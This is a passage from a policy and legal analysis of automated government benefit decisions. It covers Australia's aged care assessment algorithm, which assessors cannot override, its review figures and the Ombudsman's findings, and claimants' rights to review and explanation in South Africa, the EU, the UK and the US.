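The threshold rule works only if caseworkers can tell how much an override would help. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), an earlier study of the St. Louis records, partly tests whether they can. The researchers used machine learning to estimate how much each household would gain or lose from a change of placement, counting a placement as successful if the household stayed out of homelessness services. They then compared the households that caseworkers had upgraded with random groups of households for whom the decision tree had also predicted shelter.

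The upgraded households had more to gain than the random groups. Caseworkers did not have these estimates, so this is some evidence of skill. The downgraded households did not differ significantly from random groups in what they stood to lose, so caseworkers apparently did no extra harm by choosing them, but they did not pick the households with the least to lose either. *Budgeting Discretion* repeats the comparison with nine other sets of trees and finds the same pattern. Both upgraded and downgraded households tended to be less vulnerable than the random groups.

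The estimates may be wrong because they rest on recorded facts. If caseworkers upgraded people who had, say, a supportive sister whom the records did not mention, the estimates might count the effect of her help as an effect of the housing. Staying out of homelessness services is also an imperfect measure of success, since people may stay away because they have moved to another city or given up on getting help. Following the threshold rule is also much harder than doing better than a random choice, because the caseworker has to know roughly how large the benefit in the current case is and how it compares with the benefits in cases that have not yet arrived.

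A randomised experiment in Peru gives more direct evidence that officials can know something useful that an algorithm does not. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied analysts at the country's environmental enforcement agency, who received their case lists at random from managers or an algorithm. The share of cases they finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. But the managers were distributing work among staff, which does not require judging how much a citizen would gain from a different decision.

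*Budgeting Discretion* leaves open what happens when caseworkers misjudge benefits. The worked example suggests that such errors matter more when overrides are scarce. Suppose a caseworker underestimates the benefit to people in one group by 0.1. With two cases left, their chance of an override falls from 50 to 40 per cent. With ten left, it falls from 15 to 5 per cent, so a fairly small prejudice cuts their chance by two-thirds. A high threshold also favours people whose benefit the caseworker has overestimated, so some overrides will go to cases that only looked exceptional.

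## Australia's aged care assessments without an override

Since 1 November 2025, Australia has not let assessors override the software that decides how much government funding older people get for continuing help at home and how long they wait for it. An assessor still visits or telephones the person, but cannot replace either result, even one that looks clinically wrong. The funding comes through a program called Support at Home, which subsidises services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening.

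### From the interview to the decision

The assessors work for organisations under contract to the federal Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The five-year contracts are worth $1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

During the interview, the assessor asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), using whichever of its 11 clinical instruments are relevant. Two algorithms then process the entries. One assigns the person to one of eight funding levels or to the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Program, or classifies them as ineligible for ongoing home support. The other sets a priority category, which affects how soon the funding arrives.

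The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes the funding algorithm's three layers. The first identifies what the person can do, and the second considers how well their needs are already being met. Two women who both need help to wash can therefore be assessed differently if one has a daughter who comes every morning. The third adds "compounding factors" that make one person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support.

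The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the algorithm's first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations (formulas whose weights come from data). The algorithm therefore combines fixed rules with a statistical model.

An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision, using the information in the tool. The delegate approves access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and the funding level under section 78, but must follow the Rules. The person receives a notice and has 28 days to ask the department in writing for a review. If the assessment contained an error, the delegate has 42 days from the decision to request a correction.

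| Step | What assessors and delegates can change | What they cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and entries | Which clinical instruments to use, and how to record what they hear and see | How the algorithms weigh the entries |
| Funding level | An incorrect entry | The level that follows from correct entries |
| Priority | An incorrect entry | The category that follows from correct entries |
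| Type of care | Whether to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care | The level of any ongoing home support |
| Support plan | Goals and services, within the approved funding | The amount of that funding |

The software has an override function, which prompts assessors for a reason. They may use it to recommend the short-term services, or residential care for someone who is not also getting ongoing home support. The department reads the law as forbidding other overrides, even though the software has a step for them. The reverse was true in the Targeted Compliance Framework, where the software had no step for a choice that the law gave officials.

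### How assessors lost the override

Assessors had expected that they could use their clinical judgement to overrule the algorithm, according to the trade site HelloCare (2026). Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant in the working group that helped design the tool, told the site that the final system betrayed the group's intentions. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports from a Senate hearing that the decision to remove the override power was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before it took effect.

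On 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began, the department planned to tell assessment staff about a revised manual that "clarified" when they could override. The message said they should not use an override to move a person from, say, level 3 to level 4. The department would monitor overrides and, as part of managing the assessment organisations' contracts, raise with them any that did not fit the guidance. It promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted, but a contractor would still have good reason to discourage its staff from overriding in borderline cases.

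Officials also prepared answers to questions that assessors might ask, including how anyone could know that the algorithm would produce the correct result without their judgement. The answer to that question was that the algorithm drew on data from over 22,000 assessments, and that assessors would still use clinical judgement when they completed the tool.

Those data came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. It was run mainly to collect data for refining the classification system. The department then asked Taylor Fry, a firm of actuaries and data analysts, whether the data were fit for that purpose. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification that would operate alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25, and did not review the modelling. It said it would be prudent to run any such system for a period before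 letting it determine funding.

Taylor Fry said that whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was outside the scope of its review. It also called the department's option of keeping a human decision-maker an important consideration in its opinion. The trial and the review therefore cannot justify removing the override, although they do not show that removing it was a mistake.

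The trial also produced little data on some measures. Fewer than about 660 people (3 per cent of participants) completed each of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people did not meet the criteria for using them. That explanation is reasonable, but there were still few cases from which to learn how severe depression affects the help someone needs. Assessors also rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that these were important.

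The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from an opposition party, says officials confirmed that the current algorithm had no live trial before its introduction. The department points to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed later changes. Both accounts can be true, depending on what counts as a trial. Assessors tried out the questions in 2023, and the department used the answers to develop a formula, which it later changed. Neither the trial nor the later assessments tested the final formula under a law that prevented anyone from departing from it.

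*Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, a critical article in Open Forum, says that experts produced the scores behind the algorithm by estimating from assessment answers how much support people would need. If so, the formula approximates what experts would have recommended, and an assessor who disagrees with it is offering the same kind of evidence that its designers relied on. The article adds that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that these errors compound. Random errors can instead partly cancel out when a formula combines several measurements, but combining them will not help if several instruments all understate the needs of people with dementia.

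### The case for a fixed result

A better argument for the fixed result is that it treats people equally. The department says funding is limited and standardised assessments distribute it consistently, so people with similar characteristics and needs get the same amount. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An override that moved one of them up the queue would make others wait longer, but the assessor meets only the person who would benefit.

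Assessors would also differ in how readily they made exceptions, and people with persuasive relatives might well do better than people who live alone. The Dutch grants office had a similar problem before it brought in computers. A fixed result also protects assessors from some pressure of the kind that foster parents in Wisconsin put on staff.

The argument about limited money is weaker for at least one year. Head Topics reports that an MP, Rebekha Sharkie, told Parliament that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity. If money was left over, giving one person a higher funding level would not necessarily have taken money from another, though they might still have competed for the same care workers.

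Consistency also depends on what assessors enter. The same formula gives different results if one assessor records that a man can cook and another notices that he has stopped. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, summarising a Guardian report, says the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had not verified whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. The finding weakens the claim that the system treats similar people alike, and also the case for letting every assessor override the result, since some may not be qualified to judge it.

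A formula applied consistently can repeatedly misjudge an unusual condition. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, says the announcement came after the tool had repeatedly failed to capture how urgent their cases were.

An exception for a named disease treats everyone with that disease alike, which is consistent with the department's argument. But officials add such an exception only after they notice a pattern, and it does not help someone with a rarer illness that progresses just as fast. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. One complaint cannot show how often this happens, but it is an example of a case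 in which an assessor might have wanted to change the priority category.

The department also prepared an answer to the question of whether the algorithm would take account of hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The answer described the three layers but did not mention hardship. It also did not cover changes that are likely but have not happened yet, such as a daughter who helps every morning moving away next month. An assessor who hears about the move may have no way to make it affect the result.

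### What the review figures show

People requested many more reviews after the tool became mandatory. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a press release from opposition MP David Batt, says officials told a Senate committee that there had been 989 requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is about 14 times the monthly rate.

The increase is large but has several possible causes. People may have heard about the algorithm in the news or received less money than they expected. The new funding scale also has eight levels instead of four. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes someone with a brain tumour who was reassessed from level 3 of four to level 3 of eight. Their partner says the new level brought a fraction of the previous support. People might well ask for a review after such a cut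 even if the algorithm had applied the new rules correctly.

Liao gives the results as of early June 2026, by which time the department had finalised 606 of the requests.

| Result by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, result not stated | 65 |
| Not finalised | 383 |
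| Total | 989 |

Reviewers changed 132 (59 per cent) of the 224 decisions that they either changed or affirmed. This figure does not measure the algorithm's overall error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a result that looks wrong, and nobody reviewed the results that people accepted, whether because they were satisfied or too ill to argue.

The review figures don't establish the algorithm's error rate. Suppose it had classified 80,000 people. If the 132 changed decisions were its only errors, the rate would be under 0.2 per cent. But reviews could also have changed 132 decisions if the algorithm had made 8,000 errors, a rate of 10 per cent, and most of the people affected had never asked for a review.

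Some people may have withdrawn their requests because a correction or a new assessment solved the problem, and others because they gave up or died. Some of the 102 requests from people with no legal right to a review may still have concerned wrong results. The published breakdown does not explain the remaining 65 requests. The 132 changes amount to 22 per cent of all 606 finalised requests, but that is not an error rate either, because reviewers may never have looked at the merits of the withdrawn cases.

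It is also unclear what a changed decision shows about the algorithm. According to the department's papers, the Rules do not allow anyone to approve an ongoing funding level other than the one the tool produces. If this applies to reviewers too, they could change a level only by finding an error in the entries. In that case, some of the 132 decisions may have been wrong because an assessor misheard an answer, and some of the 92 affirmed decisions may have been clinically wrong even though they followed from accurate entries.

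### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) argued at the time for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. Anderson published a 104-page report on 26 October, concluding that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

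EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's finding that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, the automated debt scheme. The first was that people affected by automated decisions should get a plain explanation and a way to seek review, and that agencies should publish the rules and algorithms they use. The second was that an official body should check how such systems work in practice.

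The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department was more open about it. A year earlier, a departmental official had said in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both may have been right, because somebody with the equations can work through the calculation but an older person with only a decision notice cannot. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

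According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he also said that the department had failed to understand important parts of the law it had itself drawn up, and might still not understand them. The late change to the manual fits that criticism, although the department may have understood its powers and simply explained them late. According to Social Mag, he also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect problems.

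The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. According to Orange City Life, the Ombudsman considered many results inappropriate, but without such a test the proportion is unknown. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has more than 150 examples of incorrect results. These are worth investigating, but providers earn more when their clients have more funding, and people who collect examples of errors do not usually count the correct results.

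To measure the algorithm's error rate, several experienced clinicians would need to assess each person in a random sample of recent cases without knowing the algorithm's result. How often they disagreed with one another would matter as much as how often they disagreed with the algorithm, because if two clinicians often chose different levels for the same person, an override would sometimes replace one debatable result with another.

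In its response, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 later ones. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News, he found that government statements had given the impression that the trials and consultations concerned the current model.

Of his ten recommendations, the most important for assessors was that Parliament should let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Extra funding is in nearly every older person's best interests, so the best-interests test could justify almost any increase and would do little to protect the people still waiting. The clinical test at least requires a clinical reason for departing from the result.

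The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The health and aged care ministers conceded that the system "isn't always getting it right". They promised an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms and expect to publish its report in the first half of 2027.

### The assessor's four powers

At the Senate hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm. Assessors hear the older person, which gives them one of an arbitrator's four powers almost in full. They can ask a follow-up question, notice a bruise from a fall, and decide that a memory test is necessary. This matters a great deal because the algorithm uses only the information they enter.

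Assessors can see only part of how the tool reached its result. They know what they entered and can look up the first two layers of the funding algorithm in the Rules. But if a person asks why she is on level 4 when her neighbour is on level 5, the answer may be in the equations. The October release may help with questions about funding, but it did not cover the priority algorithm.

Assessors can change the result only indirectly, by correcting an entry. This gives them a reason to alter accurate entries, as staff in Wisconsin did. The evidence here does not show how many Australian assessors do this, if any. The department's plan to monitor overrides would not detect it, because an assessor who had exaggerated an entry would not need to use the override function.

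They also cannot properly answer for the result. The delegate makes the formal decision but can defend a funding level only by saying that it follows from the Rules and the entries. An assessor who thinks the level is wrong can tell the person so and explain how to ask for a review. That advice is useful, but the dispute then goes to someone who was not at the interview.

### Attempts to restore human judgement

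The Senate has voted to give assessors back the power to change results. The Greens, the Coalition and Senator Pocock sponsored a bill that, according to Aged Care Insite, would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. According to Liao, decision notices would also have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the result was wrong could have a new assessment.

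If overrides can only increase funding or priority, assessors will correct underestimates but leave overestimates alone. Most people would consider this kinder, but it would raise costs even if the algorithm's errors were evenly balanced, so the government would have to find more money or make other people wait longer.

The governing Labor party opposed the bill in the Senate. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the minister then promised to develop a mechanism of his own. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, and by early October the petition's organiser was accusing the government of blocking it there. The bill had apparently still not become law in late November, when a Senate committee called for the same change.

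The Community Affairs References Committee had been examining Support at Home since November 2025. Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program* gives the committee's reporting date as 24 November 2026, but the committee extended its inquiry until November 2027 and issued an interim report with 19 recommendations. One was to change the law immediately so that clinicians can override the algorithms during assessments. Another, mentioned in Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026), was to review what older people have to pay towards their services. Labor's senators reserved their comments for the final report. The committee's chair is a Green and the Coalition welcomed its findings, so the committee's support for an override comes largely from the parties that sponsored the bill.

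The government has chosen to send difficult cases upwards instead. UA.News reports that a procedure announced in July lets assessors refer mistaken decisions to the department, and that the Ombudsman doubted it was enough. On 16 October the government announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Press accounts do not make clear whether the new route replaces the July procedure or implements it.

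Liao says the escalation pathway lets assessors change the entries, but that the algorithm still determines the funding level. If that remains true in January, the officials who receive these cases will be able to look for mistakes in the entries but not correct a result that is wrong despite accurate entries, such as a ten-month wait for someone whose illness is progressing quickly. Letting them correct such results would probably require changing the Rules or the Act.

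The escalation pathway also depends on assessors referring the right cases. If each referral takes an hour of unpaid paperwork, or the department treats frequent referrals as a sign of poor work, assessors may refer only the most extreme cases. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the pathway "a sensible approach". He also wants independent advocates to take part. This could help older people whose assessors do not refer them, provided the advocates can start a review themselves.

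## What a citizen can challenge, and before whom

When a caseworker cannot change a result, the citizen has to take the dispute to someone else. That person may be able to correct a mistaken fact but not change the rule that made that fact relevant, or may be able to change the result but not be allowed to consider new evidence.

Suppose an unemployed woman in South Africa earns about R200 a month from odd jobs. Her aunt dies, and relatives send R3,000 to her bank account, which she uses to pay the undertaker. She then applies for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month to adults of working age who cannot support themselves. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) automatically checks how much money went into her account that month. The total is R3,200 and the limit is R624, so the software refuses her claim regardless of what the money was for.

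Two staff members of a legal centre describe a case like this, without the figures, in an opinion article in Daily Maverick. The case is hypothetical, but Judge Leonard Twala (2025) found in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that the bank check had this flaw and treated every deposit as income, whatever its purpose.

### A fact, its legal meaning and the rule

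The woman could dispute the refusal in three ways.

| What she disputes | Her argument | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The R3,000 was for a funeral and went to the undertaker | A caseworker who can accept the invoice and correct the record |
| How the rule applies | Money that relatives sent once, for a funeral, is not "income" | A caseworker, if the agency leaves them room to interpret the word; otherwise a tribunal or court |
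| The rule itself | SASSA should not treat a bank total as proof of her means | The minister or a court |

On the government's reading of the regulations, an official could believe everything she said about the funeral and still refuse the grant. A person had insufficient means if they were "not in receipt of income or financial support", but the regulations did not define either term. The government took the terms to cover gifts and other one-off payments.

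Twala read the words more narrowly. He held that "income" means money that someone receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other regular money that benefits the recipient and that they are legally entitled to. On his reading, the R3,000 does not count, so her income is R200 and she is under the limit.

Software can make these disputes hard to tell apart. The refusal comes from a reading of "income" that the system applies to everybody, although it looks like a mistake about one woman's bank account. A caseworker can help her by correcting her record, but the next person who collects money for a funeral will get the same refusal.

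Sometimes nobody disputes the facts or the interpretation of the rules. In the British case *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), four single mothers received their wages early when payday fell on a weekend. Universal Credit counts earnings in monthly periods, so two months' pay was sometimes counted in one period, and their benefit swung up and down. A caseworker could not correct this because the software was applying the regulations correctly. The Court of Appeal held that the minister had acted irrationally by making no exception for people in this position.

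### From the refusal to a court

The woman has up to six steps to go through, and she can get stuck at any of them.

1. **Learning that software was involved.** South Africans know that SASSA automates the process. Elsewhere people may have no idea, like the British claimants whose medical conditions software matched for more than four years before the department published a description.
2. **Obtaining the reasons.** A message that her means are too high does not tell her which deposits SASSA counted. She needs at least the month, the total and the limit.
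3. **Correcting the facts.** She has the undertaker's invoice and needs somewhere to send it. If the error is in another agency's database, a caseworker may be unable to correct it. Twala found that people still appeared in tax, student aid and unemployment insurance records after they were no longer active there. He called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date.
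4. **Reaching someone who can change the result.** A help desk can explain the process but may have no power over the decision.
5. **Internal review.** The agency that made the decision reconsiders it. South Africa's rules for this grant sent applicants straight to an appeal instead.
6. **A tribunal or court.** The woman could appeal within 90 days to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. A challenge to the regulations had to go to the High Court, which is hardly practical for one person seeking R370 a month. Two organisations brought that case on behalf of the public.

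The third step caused most of the trouble in South Africa. The online form did not let applicants upload extra documents. It asked how much money they had received in the past month, including gifts, so an honest answer would have confirmed the bank's figure. On appeal, the regulations barred any evidence that the applicant had not supplied with the original application. Because the woman could not attach her invoice to the form, she could not use it on appeal either.

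According to The Citizen, the tribunal consists of independent professionals from outside SASSA and its parent department. Their independence would not help her much if they could consider only the information that led to the refusal.

### When a signed decision is still automated

In the European Union, a claimant's rights depend partly on whether software alone made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a benefit would normally have such effects. The article allows these decisions with the person's explicit consent, where a contract requires them, or where EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly need this legal authorisation.

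Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having a caseworker sign every decision. The authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The Dutch grants officers who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal would probably have failed this test. So would a caseworker who reads the whole file but may not depart from the result.

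A related problem arises when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the EU Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company might have had to explain the result, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would not have decided anything.

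The Court's case involved two separate organisations, so the judgment applies only by analogy to a caseworker who uses a score from their own agency. Later the same month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied similar reasoning to the public employment service, whose software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish how far the estimates determined what advisers did.

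That is hard for a claimant to prove. *SCHUFA* relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. In benefit cases, the agency holds the equivalent records, and a high rate of agreement between caseworkers and the software would not by itself prove that the caseworkers were deferring to it.

In *SCHUFA*, the Court said that if Article 22 applies and national law authorises the decision, the safeguards must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In the funeral case, an official would have to consider the woman's explanation. Article 22 does not require the agency to pay her while she waits.

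### How much the agency has to explain

To contest a decision, people need to know how the organisation reached it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles anyone subject to an Article 22 decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

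Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

A useful explanation for the woman with the funeral money would be short. It would list the deposits, show that SASSA counted R3,200 against a limit of R624, and note that she would have qualified without her relatives' payments. She would then know what to dispute. Telling her that she would have qualified if she had received R2,576 less would be just as accurate, but she could do very little with that.

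The choice is harder with a trained model that weighs hundreds of facts. Changes to several of these facts might each have altered the result, and the agency would choose which fact to mention. It might pick one that the claimant cannot change or has no reason to question.

Companies that supply software to agencies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court did not accept that this automatically justifies a refusal. The company has to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Governments can also restrict access by law for certain public purposes, including social security, so a claimant may still not learn which signs of fraud a system checks for.

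If a caseworker really weighs the score against the rest of the file, the decision may fall outside Article 22, even if the score changed the outcome. The claimant would then lose the clearest basis for demanding an explanation of the score.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act partly fills this gap because it also covers AI that assists a human decision. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

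| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Start date for benefits systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider that develops the system | A design that lets people understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The agency that uses it | Overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need; notice to people that the system helps decide their cases; logs kept for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
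| 86 | The agency that uses it | On request, a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputable before 2 December 2027 |

The later date, 2 August 2028, applies to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements, which include Articles 14 and 26. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, and most of the Act outside the postponed parts began to apply on 2 August 2026. A claimant could therefore argue that the right already applies. An agency would probably reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. The agency's argument seems stronger, but a court might not accept it.

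Public authorities may have longer to make older systems comply. As originally adopted, the Act gave them until 2 August 2030 to do so for high-risk systems already in use.

The Act might also not have covered a check like SASSA's. It defines AI as systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. Software that adds up deposits and compares the total with R624 seems to be excluded. Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether processing is automated, regardless of how sophisticated it is, so this older law will be more useful to many refused claimants.

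Article 26 matters most for caseworkers because it requires the overseer to have authority as well as training. An agency would not comply if it assigned oversight to someone who may only press "accept". Article 86 would give the claimant an explanation but no right to a different decision, so they would still need a review or an appeal to change it.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but it has loosened the rules on automated decisions. In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on these decisions with permission subject to safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive information such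 as health data, as many disability benefit decisions do.

A decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies as meaningful. Those regulations could matter more than the wording of the Act. If they treated a quick look at a score as meaningful, people would lose the safeguards when an official had signed off a decision but barely reviewed it.

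For a benefits agency, the change from EU law may be smaller than it sounds, because EU governments can also authorise automated decisions by statute. British claimants also have a stronger remedy in ordinary social security law. They usually have to ask the department to reconsider first (mandatory reconsideration), and can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can replace the decision with its own. The tribunal can consider new evidence about the claimant's circumstances at the time of the decision, but not later changes.

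The woman could therefore show a British tribunal her invoice, even if the department had never seen it. She would not first have to prove that software had decided her case.

### The American right to a hearing

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), before software decided claims. New York City let welfare recipients object in writing before their payments stopped but gave them a full hearing only afterwards. Recipients challenged this procedure, and the Court held that the hearing had to come first. Recipients must receive notice of the reasons and be able to present evidence in person and question adverse witnesses. An impartial official must base the decision on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons for it.

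The Court also thought it unsafe to rely on a caseworker to present the recipient's side to the deciding official, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against the recipient. An official with some earlier involvement in the case could still decide the dispute, but not one who had taken part in the decision under review. That would rule out the caseworker who had stopped the payments, even if they were fair-minded.

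The recipients in *Goldberg* claimed that officials had the facts wrong or had misapplied the rules to their cases. The Court left open whether people needed an oral hearing if they disputed only the law. That distinction makes sense for the funeral money, since a conversation could establish what the deposits were for but not whether the bank check was lawful.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a hearing before the government stopped disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against the cost to the government. It thought written procedures more suitable for disability cases, because those decisions relied mostly on medical reports. A bank total is also a written record, but its meaning may depend on whether an official believes the person who explains it. The claimants' poverty would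 also count in favour of a prior hearing.

*Goldberg* protected people already receiving payments. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* describes a new applicant, Robert Austin, who was living in a car in El Paso with his young daughter in late 2022. Texas's automated system refused them food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid (public health insurance), although they qualified. He called repeatedly but could not reach anyone who could explain the decision. Federal rules let applicants for food stamps and Medicaid ask for a hearing after a refusal, but a family without money needs that hearing quickly.

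A successful appeal can come too late to help. In Indiana, an automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient who had missed an appointment because she was in hospital. Her appeal succeeded the day after she died.

The Contrarian also cites the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which bars agencies from cutting people off because of a computer match without first verifying it and letting them respond. The law covers only federal matching programs, but it is close to what the woman in South Africa needed. SASSA could have kept its bank check and asked her about the deposits before refusing her.

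The article is an opinion piece by an entrepreneur, and its few cases cannot establish its claim that agencies are almost never made to follow these protections. It is more convincing when it points out that somebody usually has to sue, and that people who have just lost their income are poorly placed to do so.

### The South African challenge

The legal scholar Mark Gaffley calls the Social Relief of Distress grant South Africa's first large-scale, fully digital social grant. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic. Regulations in April 2022 allowed only online applications and gave the bank check priority over government databases when their results differed.

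Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Gaffley attributes the fall in recipients to the digital process, but the same regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. Applications also fell by almost half, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the drop in approvals alone does not show that software was refusing a larger share of applicants. The government later raised the limit to R624 under a court settlement.

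The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in the High Court. The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable evidence of what people had received, and said that a grant on this scale needed protection against fraud. It added that a wider appeal process could correct wrongful refusals. By then the government had conceded that the existing appeal was too narrow and should allow new evidence and a complete rehearing.

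Twala agreed that safeguards against fraud were necessary and that SASSA could ask applicants about gifts and other money. He did not think a better appeal would be enough, because people would wait too long for it. In January 2025 he declared the bank and database checks invalid. He also ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and deleted the word "not" from the appeal rule so that people could submit new evidence.

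That last change would help the woman with the invoice most directly, because she could explain the numbers on appeal instead of only having them reviewed again.

Striking down the checks altogether is more debatable. The two organisations had offered a narrower alternative for the bank check, under which SASSA would report within six months on how to fix the check's faults and disregard its results until the court was satisfied. This might have preserved a useful test without making it the sole basis for deciding claims. Twala would reply that the government had defended the check despite knowing its faults. He also concluded that the state was using it to reduce the number of recipients and save money. But the check would be unreasonable even if its designers had only wanted to prevent fraud, because it cannot distinguish wages from money for a funeral.

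Hearing everyone in person would be expensive. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million. A ten-minute conversation with each of the other 5.7 million would take 950,000 hours, or a month's work for more than 6,000 officials. SASSA would need far fewer officials if it spoke only to people who were rejected solely because of their bank total and who said that the money was not income.

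The Daily Maverick article raises a further argument, which the Global Center on AI Governance put to the appeal court. Section 71 of South Africa's data protection law, the country's counterpart to Article 22, limits purely automated decisions. According to the article, it guarantees human intervention and a clear explanation. Twala based his ruling instead on the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance, so the appeal court could decide the case without settling how section 71 applies to benefits.

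GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (2025) reports that Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal because the case was complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. An appeal ordinarily suspends a South African court order, so people whom SASSA refused in the meantime could not count on the new appeal rule.

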